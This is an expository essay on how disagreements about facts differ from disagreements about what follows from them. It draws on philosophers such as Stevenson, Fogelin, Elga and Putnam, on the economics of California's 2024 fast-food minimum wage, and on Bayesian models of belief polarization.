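# Disagreement About Facts and Disagreement About Their Implications

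## What people can disagree about, and what counts as productive

People can disagree about facts, meaning how things are or were, and about what to infer from them, such as what caused an event, what will happen next, who deserves blame, or what a government should do. The two kinds of disagreement usually occur together. People who argue over a policy, for example, tend to dispute the figures behind it as well. This raises the questions of whether they must settle the figures before they can argue usefully about the policy, and whether doing so would be enough.

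A dispute about a minimum wage shows how the mixture works. In April 2024 California raised the minimum hourly wage in large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. The law, Assembly Bill 1228, applies to chains with at least 60 locations nationally, with some exemptions, according to Texas A&M University's *Higher Wages, Fewer Employees* (2026). Suppose one person calls the law a mistake because it destroyed jobs, and another calls it a success because it gave workers a living wage. Behind those two sentences lie premises of five kinds:

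- A *factual premise* is a claim about how things are or were, such as what the minimum was before April 2024 or how many people worked in the covered restaurants.
- A *causal premise* is a claim about what leads to what, such as that the law, and not a weak economy, reduced the number of jobs.
- A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, such as that a similar law in another state would close restaurants.
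- A *definitional premise* fixes what a word covers, such as how much pay makes a "living wage" or whether shorter hours count as lost jobs.
- An *evaluative premise* is a claim about what is good, bad or more important, such as that higher pay for most workers outweighs lost jobs for a few.

*Four Types of Disagreement*, an online forum post, sorts disagreements into those about facts, values, strategy and labels, and includes forecasts under facts. This report treats forecasts and causal premises as separate categories because people can rarely check them during the argument.

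People in a dispute often mistake one kind of premise for another. An early estimate put the fall in California's fast-food employment at 2.7 percent, or about 18,000 jobs. In *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?*, Richard McKenzie (2025), an economist who opposes minimum wages, points out that supporters quote the percentage, which seems small, while opponents quote the number of jobs, which seems large. The two sides could agree on both numbers and keep arguing, because they disagree about how much a loss of that size matters.

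### Belief and attitude

The philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the standard account of this difference in a 1941 essay included in *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people *disagree in belief* when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They *disagree in attitude* when one favours something that the other disfavours, or favours less, so that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and again neither will let the matter rest. For example, friends who want to dine together may prefer different restaurants.

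The topic of an argument does not show which kind of disagreement it is. If two people differ over whether most voters will favour a tax, they disagree in belief, even though their beliefs are about voters' attitudes.

Stevenson's main example is also a wage dispute. A union representative holds that a company ought to pay more, and the company's representative disagrees. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living or the company's earnings, but Stevenson argued that their disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, since it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the present wage. Once the company comes to favour the raise, the union stops arguing about living costs, even if the two still disagree about them.

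Attitudes often depend on beliefs, so resolving a disagreement about beliefs can resolve one about attitudes. A child who comes to believe that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it. A manager who opposes a raise only because she expects it to bankrupt the company may drop her opposition after seeing the accounts. But Stevenson wrote that two people could share all their beliefs, make no logical error and overlook no evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example from his 1944 book, in which John agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but still wants to play.

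Stevenson did not claim to know how often people who agree in all their beliefs still disagree in attitude, which is an empirical question. He treated the assumption that complete agreement in belief would always bring agreement in attitude as a "heuristic maxim". The maxim is useful because it keeps people looking for discrepancies in their beliefs, but it has no evidence behind it.

Attitudes also influence beliefs. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published in 1953), the economist Milton Friedman observed that experts and laymen alike are tempted to reject factual conclusions whose policy implications they dislike. So what looks like a disagreement in belief may be driven by a disagreement in attitude, and new evidence may then do little to end it.

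One can use the distinction without accepting Stevenson's wider theory that moral judgments express attitudes at least as much as they describe anything. But the distinction assumes that factual and evaluative claims can be separated fairly cleanly, which Hilary Putnam, among others, denied.

### Disputes about words

Some disagreements are about the meaning of words, rather than about the world or what to favour in it. William James described a group of people arguing over whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks around a tree and the squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. Everyone accepts this description, so they disagree only about what "go round" means.

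The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turned the example into a test. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that would help settle the original dispute if resolved. If they find one, the dispute has substance, and they can argue about that sentence instead; otherwise, the dispute was merely verbal. The dispute over "go round" is merely verbal because the parties have nothing left to disagree about without that phrase. In a murder case, the parties can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether the accused used the knife.

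When two sides disagree about what something *is*, Chalmers recommends replacing the disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's definition. "Living wage", which Friedman thought ambiguous, could become living wage₁, enough to support one adult, and living wage₂, enough to support a family. If both sides agree that $20 an hour provides the first but not the second, they have no factual dispute about the phrase. They may still disagree about an evaluative premise, namely which of the two a law should aim for.

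The test also helps with rival summaries of the research. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* reports a review that reached the conclusion in the title. UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) describes another review, by David Neumark and Peter Shirley, which found that most American studies show a higher minimum wage lowers employment, especially among younger and less-educated workers. These conclusions can both be true, because a study that finds a small job loss supports each of them. That leaves real questions, such as how large the typical loss is and whether to look at teenagers or at all low-wage workers.

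Chalmers thought that words sometimes matter. Whether a restaurant belongs to a covered chain is partly a question of definition, and its workers' pay depends on the answer. Words like "torture" and "terrorism" carry condemnation, so people have reason to argue over what they cover. Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for giving a word a new meaning while keeping its power to praise or condemn. In those cases, Chalmers's test may find no disagreement in belief even though people still disagree in attitude. The test can also fail when a concept is so basic that the language has no other words for it. If "good" were our only moral word, banning it would stop people from expressing a moral disagreement but wouldn't show that the disagreement was verbal. Chalmers expects such failures to be rare.

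### What makes a claim verifiable

In an argument, a claim is *verifiable* if both sides could check it by a procedure they both accept. McKenzie gives California's minimum wage before the fast-food increase as $16.50. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $16.00. The difference matters because the increase is 21 percent by the first figure and 25 percent by the second, but anyone can resolve it by looking up the state's official rate for April 2024.

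An official record can settle a factual dispute only for people who trust it. The political theorist Hannah Arendt stressed in *Truth and Politics* that facts about events rest on witnesses, documents and monuments, and that a person who suspects one witness can appeal only to other witnesses, not to a higher authority. Whether a fact can be verified therefore depends partly on who is arguing. In what Robert Fogelin called deep disagreements, which grow out of clashing framework beliefs, the two sides may share no procedure for settling the question.

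Forecasts fail the test simply because the event has not happened yet. Waiting does not always help. The Berkeley economist Michael Reich told Fortune (2026) that other policies will make the later effects of minimum wages hard to isolate. He cited a study that found a 3.1 percent drop in California's private-sector employment after the federal government stepped up immigration enforcement. Fast-food jobs could therefore fall as forecast for reasons unrelated to the wage law.

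Causal claims have this problem even when they are about the past. To say that the law reduced employment is to compare California with a California that never passed the law, which nobody can observe. Economists estimate what would have happened there from places that did not change their laws. Clemens and colleagues did this with two public data sets. They estimated that the law had reduced fast-food employment by 3 percent in one and 1.5 percent in the other after one year, and by about 3.5 percent in both after two years.

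Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two sources and reached a different answer. Dube estimates that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent. A standard comparison of California with other places gave an elasticity (the percentage change in employment for each one percent rise in wages) of −0.19, which implies that the wage increase reduced employment by roughly 1.3 percent. Giving more weight to places whose earlier employment had followed a path like California's changed the elasticity to −0.04, which implies a loss of roughly 0.3 percent. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the elasticity ranged from −0.29 to +0.26, or from a modest loss to a modest gain.

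These economists accept the same employment records but don't agree on how to infer the law's effect from them. Friedman thought this difficulty was general in the social sciences, because researchers can seldom run controlled experiments and must rely on whatever evidence events happen to produce. A finite body of evidence always fits more than one hypothesis. For instance, if a tax raises a product's price by exactly the amount of the tax, the market may be competitive, or it may be a monopoly facing a particular pattern of demand. Friedman concluded that consensus on causal claims comes slowly and that failed hypotheses keep returning, not that such claims are untestable.

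### Arendt on factual truth

Arendt wrote "Truth and Politics" after the controversy over *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, during which, she said, people had lied about what she had written and the facts she had reported. She separated rational truths, such as those of mathematics, from factual truths, such as Trotsky's role in the Russian Revolution. Factual truths are more fragile, because a fact that a regime has erased from every record is probably gone for good, whereas someone might rediscover a lost theorem.

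Arendt held that people with different interests and passions will form widely different opinions, and that these are all legitimate as long as they respect factual truth. She wrote that "freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed." She considered the objection that no fact is free of opinion, because historians always select and interpret. She replied that each generation may rearrange the facts from its own perspective but may not alter them. She illustrated this with a story about Georges Clemenceau, France's leader at the end of the First World War. When asked what future historians would say about who was to blame for the war, Clemenceau said he did not know, but he was certain they would not say that Belgium had invaded Germany.

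People may argue indefinitely about who is to blame for a war, which is an implication drawn from factual premises such as which army crossed which border. In *Truth in the Public Sphere*, Staelens (2011) takes Arendt to mean that once people debate the border crossing itself, the debate is no longer political, because differences of perspective have no bearing on what happened. In *Careless Speech*, Hyvonen (2018) compares facts to public infrastructure, in that they limit debate and also make it possible.

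### Two claims to test

Arendt's view suggests a *necessity claim*, that people can disagree productively about implications only if they agree on the facts. This goes further than Arendt, who wrote about which opinions are legitimate, not which arguments achieve something. The claim is more demanding the more "the facts" include. Arendt had in mind what she called "brutally elementary data", which in the California case would be the date of the law, the new wage and the size of the chains it covers. It is plausible that people who cannot agree on those cannot argue productively about the law's implications. But if the facts also have to include the law's effect on jobs, the necessity claim would count most arguments about policy as unproductive, including the one between Dube and Clemens and colleagues.

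People can also argue from a claim without believing it. A commentary in The Sling accepted the 2.7 percent job loss for the sake of argument and replied that the other 97.3 percent of affected workers had gained from higher pay. The 2.7 percent figure then belongs to the *shared ground*, the claims and procedures that both sides accept for the argument. With the figure granted, the two sides can examine the evaluative premise that gains for many justify losses for a few. They can also examine the causal premise that higher pay leaves workers better off, which the commentary assumed. McKenzie argues that employers recover the cost of higher wages by cutting benefits and demanding more work, which could leave even the workers who keep their jobs worse off.

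The *sufficiency claim* is that once people agree on the facts, their disagreement about implications will be productive. Friedman held something close to it. He judged that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, differ over economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences, with the minimum wage as his example. If people shared the same objectives, he wrote, agreement about the economic consequences "would certainly go a long way toward producing consensus". He allowed that they might still differ about political or social consequences. Stevenson's example of the football-playing John is a reason for caution about the claim, as is Arendt's expectation that people who respect the same facts will still differ widely.

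McKenzie thinks history has refuted Friedman, because after hundreds of studies the policy dispute is as wide as ever and each side has its own findings to cite. But economists never agreed on the facts, so this is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that factual agreement would be sufficient to settle the dispute. It is stronger evidence against the hope that more research will produce that agreement.

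Testing either claim requires a definition of "productive" that does not depend on how the participants feel afterwards. Agreement is a poor criterion, since people also give in because they are tired, outnumbered or charmed. Here, a *productive disagreement* does at least one of three things that an outsider could observe.

A productive disagreement may help both sides agree on which premise divides them. Chalmers counted this as progress, even when they continue to disagree about that premise.

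A disagreement may be productive because it changes someone's belief for a stated reason. A researcher can record what people believe before and after an argument and ask why they changed their minds. The reason has to bear on the claim. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialized medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club, and most people would not call that learning from an argument. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because people can be wrong about why they changed their minds. A person can also move from a true belief to a false one for a reason that seemed good.

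A disagreement may also yield a test or a decision that both sides accept. Stevenson's union and company might take their dispute to arbitration because each would rather lose than remain deadlocked, even though neither has changed its view of the right wage.

By these criteria, economists can argue productively about California's law without agreeing on its effects. Dube discussed the first version of the paper by Clemens and colleagues, who then revised it to discuss Dube's results. Their estimates still differ. If both sides would now attribute the difference to the choice of comparison group, they have found the premise they disagree about.

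## Philosophical arguments about how much common ground an argument needs

Dube could argue usefully with Clemens and colleagues about California's wage law partly because they shared so much common ground, including the employment records and most of their profession's methods. Philosophers disagree about how much common ground an argument needs. Much of their debate responds to Robert Fogelin's article *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), in which he argued that fair-minded people can accept all the same facts and still be unable to settle their dispute by argument.

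### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin began with an ordinary exchange between two people running errands. The driver says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion would rather go to the supermarket last so the ice cream doesn't melt. The driver objects that traffic in that direction is terrible at this hour, and the companion points out that it is Saturday. Neither mentions where the shops are or that fresh fish is better than rotten fish, but every reply depends on both of them taking such things for granted.

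From cases like this, Fogelin built an argument with four premises:

1. People can argue only against a background of shared beliefs, shared preferences and shared procedures for settling disagreements.
2. The less of this background they share, the less possible it is for them to argue at all.
3. Some disagreements come from a clash between *framework propositions*, the underlying principles on which a person's other reasons depend.
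4. The parties cannot get round such a clash by debating the framework propositions directly, because each one belongs to a whole system of beliefs, models and ways of acting that support one another.

He concluded that argument cannot resolve these "deep" disagreements, and that only non-rational persuasion is left.

The first premise allows people to disagree about the facts. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up, because they both trust the record book. Fogelin thought that if the book doesn't convince one of them, the other is wasting time by talking to him. He supported the second premise by pointing to the words people use to criticise one another's arguments. Calling someone pig-headed means saying that he is resisting reasons he would accept if he had less at stake, so the charge makes no sense against a person who has never accepted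 reasons of that kind.

Robert Fogelin's first example of a deep disagreement was abortion. People on opposite sides may agree about when a fetus's heart starts to beat, when brain waves appear and when the fetus could survive outside the womb. They may even agree that human life is sacred. They still disagree about the moral status of the fetus, which biological facts do not settle. Someone who believes that an immortal soul enters the egg at conception holds that belief as part of a religious tradition, so an argument about the soul soon becomes one about the tradition.

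Fogelin's other example was racial quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair to individuals, since some people who benefit never suffered from prejudice, some who did suffer get nothing, and some who lose out gained nothing from past injustice. Supporters can accept all of this and reply that the white majority wronged black people as a group, and that the group therefore has a claim to redress. He thought the two sides might agree on every historical and statistical point and still be unable to resolve the dispute, because one side assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other assumes that groups can have them too.

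These examples are evidence against the hope that people who agree on the facts will come to agree on policy, but weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim, which says only that their disagreement will be productive. If the two sides in the quota dispute realize that they differ over the moral claims of groups, they have found the premise that divides them, even if they can make no further progress. Fogelin also did not say that deep disagreements are common. He noted that someone who thinks conservation is impious because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases.

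### What counts as resolving a disagreement

Fogelin treated people as either sharing enough to settle a dispute or too little to argue about it. Lugg pointed out in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986) that people may share enough to argue but not enough to settle the matter. The debates over abortion and quotas look like this. The participants understand and answer one another's arguments, and some do so at a very high level.

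Lugg also denied that people who argue must rely on what they already agree about. They can show that their own view has an unnoticed strength or that the other has a hidden weakness, and may reach a common position only at the end. He thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that the quota dispute would become resolvable, and he believed the two sides were already moving towards a position both could accept. Later events give that prediction little support. When the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, the justices split along ideological lines. The ruling changed the law but did not bring the two sides closer on whether groups have moral claims.

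The epistemologist Richard Feldman gave a different reply in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. Two people can stop disagreeing about a claim by both accepting it, both rejecting it, or both suspending judgment. Suppose they disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and each finds support in a different but equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Until they have a reason to prefer one of the books, both should suspend judgment. This would resolve their disagreement without settling who won.

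Feldman saw no reason to treat "groups have moral standing" differently. A person's total evidence either supports that proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and there is a rational response in each case. He considered three ways of defending Fogelin:

- The parties may have different evidence. But they can usually share it, and if one of them has evidence that is hard to convey, she can at least report that she has it.
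- There may be more than one reasonable way to read the same evidence. But then the parties can discuss which reading is better, and if both readings are acceptable, neither party can call the other's view wrong.
- Framework propositions may lie beyond rational assessment. But then neither party has grounds for thinking that her own framework is the correct one, so both should suspend judgment.

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, argues that this sense of "resolution" is too weak. If one person is certain that a claim is true and another is certain that it is false, both can become neutral as soon as they learn that they disagree, before either has offered a reason. They then agree only that the claim is either true or false, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Henderson calls an argument productive only if it increases the parties' common ground in relevant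 ways, and she thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument could do that.

Feldman conceded that governments have to adopt policies even when the evidence is neutral. But he thought that a person who ends up suspending judgment has made progress, because she has learned that her earlier view depended on a principle she could not support. She has changed a belief for a stated reason, so the disagreement was productive in at least that respect, unlike one in which someone suspends judgment merely to end the quarrel.

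The two sides in this exchange also mean different things by "rational". Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, calls a disagreement *objectively* irresolvable if no objective rule of rationality would allow the parties to resolve it, and *subjectively* irresolvable if they cannot reach agreement by following their own beliefs about rationality and evidence. Melchior finds it implausible that a scientist and a creationist who disagree about the age of the Earth should both suspend judgment. Feldman could answer that the evidence favours the scientist, so the rational resolution is for the creationist to give way. But a creationist who thinks that scripture outweighs fossils has no reason, by his own standards, to do so. Fogelin's pessimism is more plausible about subjectively irresolvable disagreements, which are also the kind that matters to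 two people trying to convince each other.

### Whether shared procedures are enough

The creationist's case also bears on the necessity claim, that people must agree on the facts to argue productively about what follows from them, because the age of the Earth is a question of fact. Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, rejected even the weaker view that they must share some beliefs about the topic. On this account, they must share some word meanings to understand each other, but otherwise need only certain procedural commitments and skills. Each must be willing to defend a challenged belief and to respond rationally to evidence. Neither may prevent the other from stating or doubting a view. Both must speak sincerely and clearly, and they must be able to work out where they disagree.

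Phillips returned to the baseball fans, calling them Boris and Doris. Boris might reject the record book because he has found many errors in other books from the same publisher, or because he attended every game that season. Doris could still have a worthwhile argument with him about whether the book is reliable.

People can also acquire common ground while arguing. A paleobiologist who argues that all living things descend from an organism that lived three billion years ago can teach a layperson the few facts the argument depends on. Phillips accepted that it is harder to argue with someone who shares few of one's beliefs, because it takes longer to find the source of the disagreement and people dislike questioning their central convictions. Time may also be short, as when two doctors with opposed views on bioethics have only minutes to decide on a treatment. But these are practical difficulties,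 and some of them ease with time. Phillips compared changing a belief to loosening a tooth, which may take weeks.

Vaccine safety is a harder test, because people dispute both the facts and how to establish them. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* (Wee, 2025) describes a disagreement between a scientist and a sceptic. The scientist cites statistics showing that autism is no more common among vaccinated children. The sceptic cites children who reportedly showed the first signs of autism soon after a jab, and she regards these cases as the clearest possible evidence. She therefore concludes that the statistics have missed something, such as an unknown biological factor, unreported symptoms or a cover-up by scientists.

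Both of them could honour all of Phillips's commitments. They could speak sincerely, listen, answer each challenge and respond to the evidence as they understand it. But they disagree about what good evidence is, so they reach different conclusions even when both keep the commitment to respond rationally to it.

Phillips could reply that the scientist and the sceptic can argue about that too, just as Boris and Doris can argue about the record book. Whether they can depends on what else they both accept. Boris can persuade Doris that the publisher makes mistakes only if they both trust some other source that shows the mistakes. The scientist might point out that children receive some vaccines at about the age when parents first notice signs of autism, so some children will show signs soon after a jab by coincidence. The two could agree to count how many children first showed signs in the month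 before the jab and how many in the month after. A sceptic who trusts the medical records could accept that test, but one who believes scientists falsify the records could not, and might have no other test to offer that the scientist would accept.

Phillips seems right, then, that people need not agree on the disputed fact or on most of the facts around it. But for one of them to convince the other, or for both to agree on a test, they need some common view of what counts as evidence on the topic or whose reports to trust, which the list of requirements omits. That view is partly about facts, such as whether scientists falsify records. Without this common view, the scientist and the sceptic might still discover that their disagreement comes from how much they trust researchers, which neither may have realised at the start.

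Wee's sceptic is invented, so the example shows what such a dispute could be like but not how often it occurs. It has some real-life support from Lee McIntyre, whom Wee cites. He spent time with flat-earthers and found that they relied heavily on what they could observe for themselves and did not reason about evidence as scientists do.

### Hinge commitments

Some philosophers explain such cases with an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, on which Fogelin drew. Wittgenstein observed that people can doubt some things only because they hold others fixed, as a door can turn only because its hinges stay in place. A *hinge commitment* is something a person takes for granted whenever she weighs reasons, such as that she has hands or has never been to the moon. On this account, people disagree deeply when their hinges differ, as those of a religious believer and an atheist may. Neither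 can simply argue the other out of a hinge, because people weigh any reason in light of the hinges they already have.

Hinge theorists disagree about whether it is rational to hold a hinge. According to Melchior's survey of the debate, Crispin Wright thinks that people are entitled to trust their hinges, while Duncan Pritchard thinks that hinges are not beliefs at all and that nobody can assess them rationally. Pritchard is still fairly hopeful because he thinks everyone shares one overarching hinge, which is that we are not radically mistaken in our beliefs. He also thinks other hinges can shift indirectly as a person's wider beliefs change. For example, a flat-earther who gradually learns how eclipses and satellite navigation work may stop taking it for granted that the Earth is flat.

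The hinge account fits Fogelin's examples badly. Lugg noted that Wittgenstein was writing about statements that it makes no sense to deny, such as that one has two hands, whereas people can reasonably doubt that groups have moral claims. Wee objects that Pritchard assumes people with different hinges still share the same standards of evidence, but the vaccine sceptic apparently does not share other people's standards.

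Wee instead argues that deep disagreements arise when two sides have very different models of what counts as evidence, fairness, or another concept that people cannot reason without. In the quota dispute, one side may model fairness on equal opportunity and the other on equal outcomes. A politician who says that equal opportunity is the ideal but that society hasn't reached it yet may differ from her opponents only about strategy. If she says that the powerful always use equal opportunity to entrench their position, the disagreement is probably deep.

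Michael Lynch offers another explanation, in which the parties disagree about basic principles concerning which methods to trust. People can defend such a principle only by relying on it, which is circular. For instance, someone who doubts that memory is reliable will not be reassured by another person's memory of having remembered things correctly.

Melchior thinks that philosophers should stop looking for the correct theory of deep disagreement, drop the notion, and study the different kinds of disagreement separately. Philosophers test theories of knowledge against widely shared intuitions about who knows what, but "deep disagreement" is a technical term that Fogelin introduced, and there are no shared intuitions about it. Philosophers also disagree about the standard examples. Fogelin chose abortion and quotas, but many recent authors prefer creationism and conspiracy theories.

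There is a good case for separating the quota and vaccine disputes, because they create different problems and calling both "deep" obscures the difference. The two sides in the quota dispute may accept all the facts but have no agreed way to weigh the moral claims, so their dispute tests whether agreement on the facts is enough common ground for an argument. In the vaccine dispute, the scientist and the sceptic have no agreed way to establish the facts, which tests whether an argument needs agreement on the facts at all.

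### When an opponent's opinion is evidence

You may have reason to change your mind simply because someone sensible disagrees with you, even before you hear any argument. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga asked how much weight you should give to such disagreement. He defined an *epistemic peer* as someone you think is as likely as you to be right about a question if the two of you disagree about it. On his *equal weight view*, you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own.

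His argument uses a horse race. You and a friend are equally good judges of close finishes, and you disagree about which horse won. Suppose that you were entitled to be 70 percent confident that you were right, just because the judgment was yours. After a hundred such disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times, and you could conclude that you were the better judge without having checked a single result. Elga found that absurd. He proposed this rule instead:

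new probability that you are right = prior probability that you would be right, given a disagreement in these circumstances

The prior probability is the probability you assign when you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. If you would have expected to be right half the time, your confidence should fall to 50 percent. If the day is very hot and you know your friend can't think straight in the heat, your confidence might be 80 percent.

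The rule seems to imply that people should give up nearly all their political opinions, since everyone knows intelligent people who disagree with them. Elga denied this, using the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the mistaken one if they disagree about it. She does not count Beth as a peer on this question, however clever and well informed Beth is, and Beth can reason the same way about Ann. Their disagreement therefore gives each of them little reason to change her mind. Robert Aumann proved that people with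 the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, but his theorem does not apply to people who start so far apart.

One objection is that this licenses dogmatism, because Ann defers mainly to people who already agree with her. Elga's rule can even require her to become *more* confident when she learns Beth disagrees, if she thinks Beth has been wrong often enough on related questions. Two people who followed the rule could move further apart just by hearing each other's conclusions.

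Elga replied that the rule covers only the bare fact that someone disagrees. Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments with an open mind, and a good argument can sway her no matter who makes it. He added that people do not always share the views of their political camp, so you may differ a little from a friend on related questions and still think her almost as likely as you to be right. Friends who agree on much of politics and differ only over abortion and a few related questions may well count each other as peers, or nearly so, and should then give each other's views considerable weight. Elga thought such cases make up only a small portion of disagreements about controversial issues, but he held that his view still requires far more deference than most people show.

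Critics can ask why Ann may rely on her views about souls and rights when Beth disputes those too. Ann could instead treat all these questions as one disagreement and ask how reliable Beth is about it. Elga answered that once Ann sets aside so much of her moral and political outlook, she has no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability, so the rule doesn't settle what she should believe.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defends a similar answer. She accepts a principle called Independence, under which you may not dismiss someone's opinion by relying on the disputed belief. If two diners who are equally good at arithmetic calculate each person's share of a bill, and one gets $43 and the other $49, the first cannot dismiss the second's answer on the grounds that the correct share is $43. But the principle also limits the evidence you can use to judge that someone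 *is* a peer. If a stranger disagrees with you about whether ice on the roof is causing a leak in your office, he may come from Wisconsin and know a lot about ice, or from California and never have seen snow. If you know nothing else about him, you have no good reason to count him as a peer. Vavova thinks the same is true of people whose most basic moral beliefs differ from yours. On harder questions, such as whether the death penalty is ever justified, she accepts that disagreement may require people to suspend judgment.

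These replies show that Ann need not abandon her view just because Beth rejects it, but not that her confidence is justified. If she has no independent grounds for thinking Beth as reliable as herself, she may also have none for thinking Beth less reliable.

Elga's example also suggests that verifiable claims can help people judge each other's reliability, even when those claims don't settle the main question. The cluster of issues around abortion includes factual ones, such as the age at which humans begin to feel pain. If Ann and Beth checked several such claims and Beth was right as often as Ann, Ann would have some reason to take Beth's other factual judgments seriously. It is less clear that she should also trust Beth more about ethics, because people with different moral outlooks may disagree about which abilities make someone a good judge of moral questions.

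### Putnam on facts and values

Fogelin's examples, like Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and in attitude, depend on the assumption that people can agree on the facts before discussing their values. Hilary Putnam argued against a sharp separation of facts and values in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002).

One of Putnam's arguments concerns words such as "cruel". A historian who calls a king exceptionally cruel both describes the king's conduct and condemns it. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought one could divide such a word into a factual part, roughly "causing deep suffering", and a separate moral judgment. Putnam replied that the factual part does not pick out the right cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. A person who deliberately keeps a gifted child from developing her talent may be very cruel without causing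 any obvious pain. One has to understand the moral point of using the word to know which acts it covers.

Putnam's other main argument is that scientists choose between theories partly by judging which are simple, coherent or plausible, and that these are judgments about how one *ought* to reason. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory of gravitation to a rival that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922, decades before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them. Economists make a similar judgment when they decide how closely a state's earlier employment must resemble California's for the state to be a good comparison. He accepted that these values differ from ethical ones. An economist can therefore make such a choice without taking a view on whether fast-food workers deserve a raise.

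Putnam accepted that people can usefully distinguish facts from values, but he objected to a dichotomy in which every meaningful claim is either factual or evaluative and reason has no authority over the evaluative ones. People can still draw a more modest distinction between particular claims for a particular purpose. For example, "the minimum rose from $16 to $20" is a factual claim, and "the raise was worth the lost jobs" is an evaluative one. Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" still holds for plain descriptions like the first, since no number of lost jobs shows by itself that the law was a mistake. It is less secure for a claim such as "the employer treated its staff cruelly", which is partly a description and already implies that the employer did wrong.

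Philosophers disagree more about whether any part of the view that values lie beyond reason is still defensible. A follower of Stevenson can grant that "cruel" both describes and condemns, and still hold that the condemnation expresses an attitude. But if Putnam was right, people who agree on all the plain facts may still have reasons to offer each other on the questions that remain, including whether groups have moral claims.

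People can still check claims together, because a claim can be verifiable even if it involves values. Two people who disagree about whether a restaurant exploits its staff can look up the hours and the pay before they decide what "exploits" means.

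## Formal models: when agreed evidence produces agreement and when it does not

Wee's scientist and vaccine sceptic could accept the same medical records and still end up disagreeing more than before. Probability theory can explain exactly how this happens, because it separates what a person believed before learning a fact from what she takes the fact to indicate. The models in this section treat a belief as a probability between 0 and 1. They describe ideal reasoners, so they can show what is possible for rational people but not what real people usually do.

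### Bayes' rule

Suppose someone is considering a hypothesis H and learns a fact E. Her *prior* is the probability she gave H before learning E, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. Her *likelihoods* are how probable she thinks E would be if H were true, and how probable if H were false. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

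posterior odds of H = (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false) × prior odds of H

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Learning E should make her more confident of H if the ratio is above 1, and less confident if it is below 1.

Two people who accept E can therefore disagree about H because they have different priors, different likelihood ratios, or both. The problem is milder when only the priors differ. Suppose one person gives H a prior of 0.5, another gives it 0.2, and both give E a likelihood ratio of 4. Their probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.5, so they still disagree, but both have moved toward H. After five independent facts of the same strength, both are above 0.99.

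### An agreed fact that starts a dispute

Different likelihoods can be a greater obstacle to agreement. Suppose Ruth and Owen are both undecided about whether California's wage law reduced fast-food employment, so each gives a probability of 0.5 that it did. They then learn that the covered restaurants installed many more ordering kiosks after the law, and neither doubts it. Ruth thinks chains buy kiosks mainly to replace staff, so she gives the increase in kiosks a probability of 0.8 if the law reduced employment and 0.2 if it did not. Owen thinks chains buy kiosks mainly when business is growing, so he gives it probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6.

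- Ruth's posterior odds are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × 1 = 4, which is a probability of 0.8.
- Owen's posterior odds are (0.3 ÷ 0.6) × 1 = 0.5, which is a probability of 1/3.

The two began to disagree about the law only after they accepted the same fact about kiosks. They may still argue productively if they compare their likelihoods and discover that they differ over why chains buy kiosks. But they can accept the fact without making that comparison, and each may conclude instead that the other is being obtuse.

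*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white has the stronger position. The one who assumes Smith has the white pieces concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other, who assumes Smith has the black pieces, concludes that Jones is. They can settle this by asking Smith which pieces he has. Ruth and Owen's disagreement is harder to resolve because it is about a causal premise.

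Agreement can also conceal an existing disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two people agree that a coin is fair but disagree about an unrelated event, to which one gives a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both give a probability of 1/2 to the claim that either the coin lands heads and the event happens, or the coin lands tails and the event does not happen. If they then see the coin land heads, the claim is true only if the event happens, so their probabilities for the claim change to 0.1 and 0.9. If they see tails instead, their probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1.

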